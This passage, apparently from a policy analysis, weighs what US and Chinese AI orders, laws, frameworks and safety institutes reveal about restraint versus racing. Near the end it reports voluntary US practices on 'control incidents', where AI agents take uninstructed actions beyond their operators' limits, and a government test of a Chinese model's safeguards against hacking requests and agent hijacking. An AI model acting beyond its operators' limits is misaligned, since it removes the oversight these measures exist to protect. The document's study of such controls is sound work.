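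Beijing prefers to discuss AI at the UN, so it could read this passage as a plan to resist limits in the forum where China would most likely propose them. The plan also called for research on making AI systems interpretable and controllable, and for tests of the national-security risks of frontier models. Neither gives Beijing much evidence of US restraint, because a country racing to develop AI would want both.

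### Whether the order was about restraint at all

One could object that Biden's order contained no restraint for Trump to undo. It set no maximum model size and required no licence. Commerce justified its reporting rule partly by arguing that American defence companies must build these models into their products "to remain internationally competitive". On this view, both presidents wanted the United States to lead, and a careful Chinese analyst should have changed his estimate of American restraint very little in either 2023 or 2025.

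Safety was still part of the order's purpose. Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024) reports that Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said officials wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". But the objection is mostly right about what the order required.

It is weaker as an account of what Beijing could learn from the repeal. Even an analyst who thought the order trivial saw that a new president could cancel it in a day, along with 77 others, without visible penalty. An order that really did cap training runs would be just as easy to cancel. In Fearon's terms, Biden's order did little to tie his successor's hands.

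An American promise to China may still be harder to undo than Biden's order was. Beijing had given nothing in return for the order, so Trump lost no Chinese concession by revoking it. If China had slowed its own developers in exchange, a president who broke the bargain would have risked losing that slowdown. But a similar risk did not keep Trump in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. He left it in May 2018 even though Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief.

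### Washington's new controls in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Trump therefore restored, in a weaker form, part of what he had cancelled about 16 months earlier. Biden's order required developers to start reporting before training, while Trump's lets them decline a review that takes place when the model is nearly ready for sale. The order also explicitly rules out licensing or approval before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after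 postponement last month* (2026).

Beijing may have learned more from the drafting of the order than from the order itself. An earlier version reportedly asked for up to 90 days of access. Trump withdrew it on 21 May after raising concerns that it would hinder American companies against Chinese models, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). If the report is accurate, the president would not accept even a voluntary three-month delay while China kept going. A president who wanted to race would do this, but so would one who favored restraint and might accept a longer review if Chinese developers faced one too. Nobody outside the White House can tell which of the two Trump is.

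Commerce's directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models came ten days after the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the directive barred access by foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises similar companies to consider controls that check users' nationality. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.

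The directive aimed to keep the models from foreigners, which a country that is racing has good reason to do. Americans also lost access, but only as a side effect. The directive showed that Washington can stop the use of a frontier model with a letter, which would matter if it ever promised Beijing to stop one. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the government should have this power only through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear".

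The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October is meant to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. Jay Clayton, the Force's leader, has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* The Force could still recommend limits, but its stated purpose gives China no reason to expect them.

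### How likely a reversal has to be

A US promise has little value to Beijing if the chance of reversal is higher than Beijing can accept. In the earlier example based on Patell and Guest's type-shift condition, China could accept at most a 25% chance that the United States would turn aggressive if China's alternative was war, and only 5% if China could protect itself by racing harder.

When a US president makes a promise by executive order, Beijing has to estimate how likely the White House is to change parties and how likely the new president is to revoke the order. The White House changed parties in five of the seven elections from 2000 to 2024 (71%), which is a small sample but a starting point for the first estimate.

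| Chance that a president from the other party revokes the promise | Chance of reversal at the next election | Below 25%? | Below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71% | No | No |
| 35% | 25% | Borderline | No |
| 15% | 11% | Yes | No |
| 7% | 5% | Yes | Borderline |

By the summer of 2024, Biden's order belonged in the top row because the Republicans had promised to repeal it. An American promise could persuade China to slow down only if 93% of presidents from the opposing party would leave it in place, which is a high standard for any policy in Washington.

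The table is too pessimistic because a president may revoke a promise without wanting to use AI against China. If only half of those who revoked it wanted to, the limits in the first column would double, to 70% and 14%.

It is too optimistic in another way, because it leaves out presidents who change their minds between elections. The Trump administration cut its planned review window by two-thirds within 12 days and dropped the Anthropic directive after 18 days. If Beijing expects a decisive American lead before the next president takes office in January 2029, these quick changes matter more to it than the next election.

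The same doubt applies to American promises to race. A Democratic president could revoke Executive Order 14179 as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order, so China has some reason not to treat "dominance" as a permanent American aim.

### Statutes, state laws and treaties

Other legal forms are harder to cancel than an order, though not always as hard as they look.

| Form | What it takes to create | What it takes to end |
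|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president's signature | The president's signature |
| Federal agency rule | Public notice and comments | Usually the same procedure |
| Federal statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses | The same |
| State law | The state legislature and governor | The same, a court ruling, or a federal law that overrides it |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president alone |

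A final rule would have given Biden's reporting duty some protection, but a government can leave a rule on the books and ignore it. This happened to the AI Diffusion Rule, which was issued in Biden's last weeks in office and limits exports of chips and model weights. The law firm Pillsbury says the rule remains legally in effect, although Commerce does not enforce it.

A president can also undo a statute in practice by not enforcing it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business. On 20 January 2025, the day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law. Beijing had followed that law closely and has good reason to remember that Trump chose not to enforce it.

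California, New York and Illinois have written duties for frontier developers into state law, where no president can revoke them. California's law, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order. Developers that exceed it and earn more than 500 million dollars a year must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to a million dollars per violation. That is at most 0.2% of their annual revenue, too little to stop anyone from racing. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws are about disclosure and don't limit the size of models. Still, Chinese analysts can read the published frameworks, whereas they could not read the confidential reports to Commerce.

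Washington has tried hard to remove state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then issued an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their broadband money. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier bill there, and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor plans to bring it back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

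The surviving state laws are not a signal from the federal government, which opposes them. They bind American companies whatever Washington wants, but California cannot offer China a deal. The campaign against these laws is better evidence of what the administration wants, but it too rests on measures that a later president could drop. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the main attempts of the past year was a statute.

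That may change in 2027. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, Democrats are rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers above 10²⁶ operations, so that stricter state laws survive. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Of the measures before Congress, these requirements come closest to a basis for restraint, because they cover AI-assisted AI development, which would make a decisive lead most likely.

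The Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. A statute passed over his veto would be a far stronger signal than an order, but it might only show that Congress wanted restraint, and Trump would still be in charge of enforcing it.

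A treaty with China would also need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators, and it would be easier to leave than a statute would be to repeal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had been in force for 31 years when Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without a vote in Congress, citing Russian violations.

Treaties and other agreements can include automatic penalties. Patell and Guest point to the UN Security Council resolution that backed the Iran deal. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. But those penalties applied only to Iran. When the United States left, it faced no automatic penalty, and it could have vetoed any that the Council proposed later. An agreement on AI that Beijing could trust would need a penalty that also falls on the United States and that no American president could block.

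## Chinese Party documents and rules

China has no opposition party that could win an election and cancel the government's AI policy. For an American analyst reading a Chinese text on AI safety, the chance that it will be revoked therefore matters less than whether officials or companies have to act on it. Whether they do depends on who issued the text and whom it addresses.

### From the Central Committee to the company

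The Communist Party decides policy, and state bodies turn its decisions into laws, rules and standards. The Central Committee, which has about 200 full members and usually meets once a year, adopts the broadest decisions. The Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior leaders, directs policy between those meetings.

A Party decision can reach the state quickly. On 18 July 2024, at a meeting called the Third Plenum, the Central Committee adopted a decision on reform. The next day, two days before it was published, the Party group that runs the legislature's Standing Committee met to study it and called it a "programmatic document", according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024).

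Party and state also overlap. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists a Party office as one of the law's two principal drafters. That office is also the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state regulator for the internet and AI.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Main example on AI | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | Party | Party and state bodies | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Nothing directly |
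| Politburo study session | Party leader | Officials, informally | Xi's speech, April 2025 | Nothing directly |
| Five-Year Plan | Legislature, on the Party's proposal | Ministries and local governments | 15th plan, March 2026 | Nothing directly |
| Law | Legislature | Companies and citizens | Amended Cybersecurity Law, in force January 2026 | Cybersecurity failures |
| State Council plan | Cabinet | Ministries | Yearly legislative plans | Nothing directly |
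| Ministry rule | CAC and other ministries | Companies | Rules on labels and companion chatbots | Content and uses |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies | Companies, if a regulator enforces it | Generative AI safety requirements, November 2025 | Data and content |
| Framework | Committees under the CAC | Nobody | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Nothing |

Documents higher in the table mostly carry more political weight, but legal force does not follow the same order. A company can be fined for breaking the Cybersecurity Law, whereas the Third Plenum decision places no duties on companies. The voluntary frameworks at the bottom have the most detail about frontier AI. They are the only documents in the table that discuss at any length how people might lose control of advanced AI.

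### Why instructions to officials are harder to fake

If Chinese leaders who planned to race praised AI safety in a speech to foreign diplomats, their own officials could ignore it. If they put the same words into an instruction, some officials would obey, perhaps by delaying a model's registration or spending money on monitoring. Misleading their own officials in this way would hurt leaders who planned to race, while leaders who wanted restraint would want officials to take these steps.

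In a hypothetical case where 80% of restrainers and 40% of racers would issue such an instruction, an American analyst who saw a 20% chance that China was a restrainer should raise it to 33%. But officials learn which phrases they can safely ignore, and a racer would issue an instruction it expected officials to ignore as readily as a restrainer would. If the analyst sees a 50% chance that officials will ignore this one, the figure for racers rises to 60% and the estimate that China is a restrainer rises only to 25%.

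Beijing also knows that foreigners read its domestic documents, and it publishes some of them in English. Like any index, an instruction becomes less informative once its author writes with outside observers in mind. Study material for Party members is a useful check on these documents because few foreigners read it.

### What the leadership has ordered

The Third Plenum decision contains one short passage on AI safety, in which the Central Committee promises, in the official English text, to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". This appears in an item on public emergencies, beside food, drugs and biosafety. A separate item, on managing online content and public opinion, deals with generative AI. The leadership thus treats AI both as a physical hazard and as a source of unwelcome speech. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* notes that the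 decision's 300 reforms are due by 2029, so the oversight system has a deadline, but no design for it has been published.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the choice between them can change how an American reads the text. The official translators of the decision chose "safety". The American translators of *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*, an official study guide to the decision from Study Press and Party Building Books Publishing Press, chose "security" for the same system.

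The guide tells Party members to give up "extensive growth at the expense of safety" and to govern AI while developing it, which is stronger than the decision itself. But the risks it names are to jobs, law and ethics, privacy, and the norms of international relations. It says AI should be "controllable" but does not discuss a system that escapes its operators. It also gives Party members a diplomatic reason for regulating AI, saying that China should help to lead global governance and oppose "walled gardens", a complaint aimed at American technology controls.

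China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes the decision as a sign that AI safety had risen rapidly on the Party's agenda, and reports that Politburo members had acknowledged possible disasters for humanity. The next major sign came on 25 April 2025, when Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that he spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

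Most of the published summary is about development. Xi wanted China to "win superiority" in AI and to master advanced chips. He used "autonomously controllable" to describe a system of chips and software that foreign suppliers cannot cut off, and "controllable" to describe AI that people can direct. An analyst who counts every "controllable" without checking its meaning will overestimate Beijing's concern about losing control of AI.

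The session was only the Politburo's second on AI, after one in 2018, and the Xinhua report remains the fullest public account of it, according to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. Outsiders do not know what the invited expert, Professor Zheng Nanning, told the leaders about risk or what they asked him.

Xi's phrases later appeared in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030. The plan includes a "full life-cycle risk management system for AI", as quoted in The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter aisafetychina, matches the plan's wording on monitoring, warning and emergency response to Xi's speech 11 months earlier. The match is some evidence that officials took the speech as an instruction.

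The plan names only data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as risks. It also commits China to "exploring pathways towards AGI development", which aisafetychina considers a cautious phrase because it implies neither a date nor a favoured method. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI remarkably subdued for a country whose developers had built seven of the world's 28 smartest language models. The tone could reflect caution about AI or a wish not to alarm Washington. The plan does not stop companies from training the largest models they can.

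### Where loss of control appears

The fullest Chinese treatment of frontier risk is in two advisory frameworks. The technical committee TC260, which writes many of China's AI standards under the CAC's guidance, published the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), on 9 September 2024. The introduction to the English version states that the framework was written to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments, so its audience plainly included foreigners.

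Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, concluded that the second version, published in September 2025, was mainly for domestic use. TC260 released it during China's cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the UN General Assembly a week later. The first version had also led to domestic standards, some of them already in force. However, both versions came with official English translations.

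The second version covers nearly 30 risks. It warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. To prevent loss of control, it recommends "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

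A racer could accept all of these measures, because it too would want to keep weapons recipes from terrorists and be able to switch off a failing system, and neither would take much time away from training. The scheme for grading AI systems by their level of intelligence, application and scale comes closest to regulating capability. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for the grades. The framework attaches no duties to the highest grade, but if regulators later added some, such as testing before training continues, the scheme could slow a frontier developer.

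The committee also has a bureaucratic motive. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that yearly updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy. Officials competing for influence might write about extreme risks even if the Politburo were not worried about them.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. In the introduction to its translation, CSET doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter measures while Chinese firms competed so fiercely and replaced their models so quickly.

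### The laws in force and the missing AI law

The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The new Article 20, as summarised in the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), promises state support for AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power. It also mentions ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight, but sets no threshold and creates no specific duty for developers of powerful models. The amendment raised the top fine to ten million yuan (about 1.4 million dollars) for operators of critical infrastructure and two million yuan for other network operators, but those fines are for cybersecurity failures, such as a large data leak. The article is weak evidence of restraint, because a government intent on racing would also promise its companies more computing power.

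Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described the amendment as part of a shift towards regulating AI sector by sector. The history of a broader AI law supports that view. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft for submission to the legislature, and Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) reported that it was due in 2024. Legal scholars published a model law in April 2024 that would require licences for activities on a "negative list" and only registration for the rest. The 2025 plan dropped the State Council's draft and called only for advancing legislation for AI's sound development, as law professor Zhang Linghan noted in a commentary quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025).

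MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) reports that the legislature's chairman promised only more research on AI legislation in March 2026. Two months later the State Council put comprehensive AI legislation back on its agenda, which Zhang's *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean* (2026) describes as the first official confirmation that China was drafting such a law. On 4 November Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that the government would speed up "fundamental, comprehensive" legislation, but that China still had no national AI law. The legislature's Standing Committee closed a session two days later, and Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists laws on corruption, public-interest litigation, Antarctica and water, but none on AI.

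American officials reverse AI policy publicly, through revocations and vetoes, while China's State Council shelved a planned AI law by rewording its annual list of planned legislation. Foreign analysts can easily miss such a change, and Beijing loses almost nothing by making it.

### New rules and drafts in 2026

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published a 24-point opinion telling judges how to handle AI disputes. *Пекин приручает ИИ* (2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, called it China's first comprehensive set of court rules for neural networks. Such an opinion can make a company pay for harm its system causes, but it doesn't limit what the system can do.

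The most relevant promise for frontier risk came from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. On 3 November, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng announced plans for safety standards covering AI from development to operation. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese report, described them as among the fullest guidelines yet against losing control of powerful systems. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. They would also get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under looser rules. Wang promised continued support for open AI development until 2030. The standards were still a plan, and none of the announced duties would stop a company from training a larger model.

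One Chinese draft contains a capability threshold. In October the Commerce Ministry proposed restricting the export of 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the list would cover the core technology of models trained on "important data" that have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance. A ministry spokesperson said the measure would help ensure that AI "remains under human control".

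The draft would limit who outside China can obtain such a model, but it would not stop a Chinese company from building one. It would allow the models of five to ten trillion parameters that Alibaba announced plans for in September. Like the American directive on Anthropic's models in June, the draft would keep a valuable technology from foreigners, which a country racing to develop AI would also want.

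The ministry warned that criminals and other non-state actors could use AI to attack infrastructure and government systems. Yet the draft does not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and it offers simplified licences for exports involving open-source AI. Criminals can modify open models most easily because developers cannot take back weights they have published. If China restricted these models, it would lose some of the foreign market share its companies have won with them, and so far the ministry has chosen to keep that share.

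### What "safety" means

On one reading, Chinese leaders fear losing control of advanced AI and are preparing to act. Supporters of this reading can point out that phrases Xi used in a closed meeting later appeared in the national plan, and that the NDRC has promised standards. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote that the second framework brought existential risks into policy. The leaders also have a selfish reason to worry, because an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's, and the Party has shown little tolerance for powerful actors it does not direct.

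The opposing reading is that "safety" mostly means political control, which adds no burden that a country racing to develop AI would refuse to accept. Sheehan and Singer found that control over politically sensitive content has mainly driven China's binding AI rules. Those rules have since expanded to cover companion chatbots, AI agents and the labeling of AI-generated material. But Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, judges that the rules did not dramatically slow innovation.

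Complying with content rules takes companies time and money. A Chinese government set on racing would impose the rules anyway, because the Party wants to control public speech however fast it develops AI. The burden is about the same whether Beijing intends to race or to show restraint, so the rules reveal very little about its intentions. Their scope also makes them a weak signal of restraint. The CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI exempt systems that developers do not offer to the public, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without being covered.

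The political reading also has a weakness. Xi held another Politburo session in November 2025, on managing the internet. CSET's introduction to its translation of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) concludes that he seemed to see AI more as a tool for the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it. If so, concern about political control gives him little reason to slow AI. It also does not explain why officials wrote about weapons and runaway systems.

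Both readings may be partly right. Fear of political disorder explains most of the binding rules on companies, while fear of losing control of AI appears mainly in nonbinding texts. For now, the binding rules are better evidence of what the leadership will make sacrifices for. Sheehan and Singer similarly judge that China still gives development more weight than risk in both words and practice, though they think its detailed work on safeguards may be more than symbolic.

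Washington could settle the meaning of "safety" and still not know whether China is a restrainer. Leaders who feared runaway AI might race anyway if they feared an American lead more. Others might hold back because they saw no great prize. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports a Chinese university expert's view that the idea of AGI is not driving Party policy, and that the government worries more about social, cultural and political disruption. Such a government would look restrained until it changed its mind about AGI. The new phrase in the Five-Year Plan is a reason to watch for that change.

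### Evidence that would tell the readings apart

More speeches about human control would help little, since both kinds of leadership would make them. The following choices would differ:

| Choice | If leaders fear loss of control | If "safety" means political control | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models need testing | Powerful models, including those used only inside a company | Models offered to the public | Mainly models offered to the public |
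| What testers look for | Weapons knowledge and attempts to evade operators | Forbidden content | Mainly content in binding rules, with wider risks in the frameworks |
| Publishing model weights | Limits on the most capable models | Support, if the developer obeys content rules | Support |
| What can hold up a leading model | A failed control test | Forbidden answers | No publicly known case of a failed control test |
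| Emergency planning | Drills for stopping a runaway system | Plans for removing content and calming the public | A general promise in the Five-Year Plan |

Some of these choices would be hard for foreigners to observe. Washington would learn nothing from a secret drill, and regulators rarely explain why they have held up a model. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, has proposed an emergency mechanism for AI with regular drills, and Beijing could make the drills more informative by announcing them or inviting observers. Talks between officials could also help. Sheehan argues that Americans should not simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but that detailed discussion often shows whether those officials have thought about the risk and built safeguards.

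The planned AI law and the NDRC's standards will give the clearest written evidence. The export draft shows that Chinese officials are able and willing to define a frontier model by its size and performance. If they also required safety tests before domestic training of any model above the draft's threshold of two trillion parameters, Alibaba's next generation would have to pass them. A government intent on racing would be much less willing to adopt that rule than any text Beijing has issued so far.

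## Creating, renaming and downgrading safety institutes

If Beijing required safety tests for its largest models, someone would have to run them. Britain and the United States each announced a public institute to do such testing around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and China presented its own body in Paris in February 2025. Founding an institute is a sunk cost, and running it every year is an installment cost.

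Both costs are small. The American institute receives 10 million dollars a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Each of the defence awards to leading AI companies has a ceiling of 200 million dollars, enough to fund the institute for 20 years. A government set on racing could easily afford an institute, and would want to know what its models can do anyway, so having one is weak evidence of restraint. A rival learns more from the jobs the government gives the institute and from what the institute can make companies do.

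### Name, mandate, money and power

A government can change an institute's name, its mandate, its money and staff, or its legal power over developers, and leave the rest alone. This is how the three bodies stood in late 2026:

| | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | China AI Safety and Development Association | AI Security Institute |
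| Mandate | Test models for security risks, assess rivals' models, support voluntary standards | Connect Chinese researchers and represent them abroad | Research and test for severe risks, mainly to security |
| Money and staff | 10 million dollars a year; no permanent head | No known budget; people work for member institutions | About 80 million dollars a year; more than 100 technical staff |
| Power over developers | None | None | None |

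The British budget is an estimate based on ABC News's report that the American one is about an eighth as large. None of the three bodies can make a developer hand over a model or delay its release. Where governments have such powers, other offices hold them. The reports required by Biden's executive order went to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the chip controls, and the department used export law in June 2026 to stop foreign access to Anthropic's models. Chinese regulators run what Sheehan describes as a mandatory registration and testing system.

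### The American change of June 2025

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The institute tested models that companies shared voluntarily, so it had no legal power that Trump could remove.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre kept its voluntary agreements and its tests for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess "adversary" AI systems and the state of international competition, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign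 governments, and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

Beijing could learn more from these tasks than from the new name. An administration that hoped to negotiate limits with China would want the tests, but it would have less reason to assign its testers to oppose foreign regulation. That assignment is only moderate evidence that the administration doesn't hope to negotiate, because the administration may have been thinking more about European rules than about a deal with China.

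### Whether losing the word "safety" matters

The renaming was arguably a cheap signal, since it altered little of the centre's work. On 27 May, a week before the announcement, Lutnick described that work with the questions "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He added that the government would not regulate AI. Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration planned a name that kept the word "safety", and that a draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change on behalf of an advocacy group as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

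Britain also renamed its institute, but without cutting back the work. On 14 February 2025, three days after refusing to sign the Paris statement, it changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not on bias or free speech. The institute went on testing frontier models with far more money than its American counterpart. Chinese readers may not have noticed the British change, since *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". They could hardly have missed the American one, which removed "safety" from the title and added "innovation".

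Keeping the word "safety" would also have been easy, and a government that wanted to hide its plans to race would have kept it, just as it would have signed a harmless declaration. China Focus argues that "safety" suggests a danger that both countries share, while "security" suggests an advantage over a rival. In December 2025 the international network of safety institutes, which includes the American and British bodies but not China's, also dropped the word and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group that helps NIST develop guidelines. The National (2026) quotes NIST's explanation that the new name would "reflect the group's newly expanded goals", which include AI innovation and adoption. The consortium's mandate changed along with its name, which makes the new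 name more informative.

An invented example shows how much Beijing could have learned from the 2025 renaming. Suppose 15% of restrainers and 45% of racers would remove "safety" from the institute's name. Chinese analysts who had put the chance that the United States was a restrainer at 20% should then have lowered their estimate to about 8%. But they already knew that Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and that Vance had warned against regulation in Paris. An administration that had done both would probably dislike the word "safety" whether or not it would accept a deal with China. If 40% of restrainers and 50% of racers among such administrations would remove the word, the estimate falls only from 20% to about 17%.

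The centre's latest name is even less informative, because it follows from Trump's order that agencies say "super intelligence". In late November 2026, the mandate on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* was nearly the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The centre still works on problems that most researchers would call safety. On 16 October 2026 it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for developers. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) says they cover "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operators' limits. Developers should assume that agents will often find weaknesses in the controls, and should be able to shut agents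 down quickly. They should also notify the government and confirm that an incident is contained before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

This resembles the "circuit breakers" that China's 2025 advisory framework recommends, and both are voluntary. Anyone racing to build advanced AI would want to follow most of it, because an agent that escapes its limits can damage the developer's own systems. Still, Washington has not stopped thinking about loss of control, though the centre's name might suggest otherwise to a Chinese analyst.

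### Testing Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, as summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The testers compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. They also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. Repeating propaganda has little to do with whether a model is dangerous, but it matters to a government that is competing for users.

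Lutnick presented the results as a victory, saying "The report is clear that American AI dominates," according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025). The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the label "adversary AI".

The centre did not need Z.ai's help to test GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company released in June 2026. It downloaded the published weights and ran the model on its own servers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For the capability tests, it used versions of American models with some safeguards switched off. The public cannot get these versions, so American developers had probably cooperated. Part of the test software came from the British institute.

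The testers concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its general abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, an American model six months older, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The gap with Claude Mythos Preview was small on graduate-level science questions, where GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%, but much larger on building attacks from known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, where they scored 21% and 57%.

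The assessment also tested safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models the centre had tested. None of the publicly known attacks that try to hijack an AI agent worked on it. The centre reported strengths as well as weaknesses and reproduced some of Z.ai's own benchmark results, so it would be unfair to dismiss the assessment as propaganda. However, Chinese developers cannot check every score because some benchmarks are private.

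Washington would want this information whether it meant to restrain AI development or to race. It could not negotiate sensibly about dangerous models without knowing what Chinese models can do, and it would need the same knowledge to measure its lead. The tests alone are therefore weak evidence of American intentions. Lutnick's boast and the word "adversary" are somewhat stronger evidence, and they also make the centre an awkward partner for any Chinese institute.

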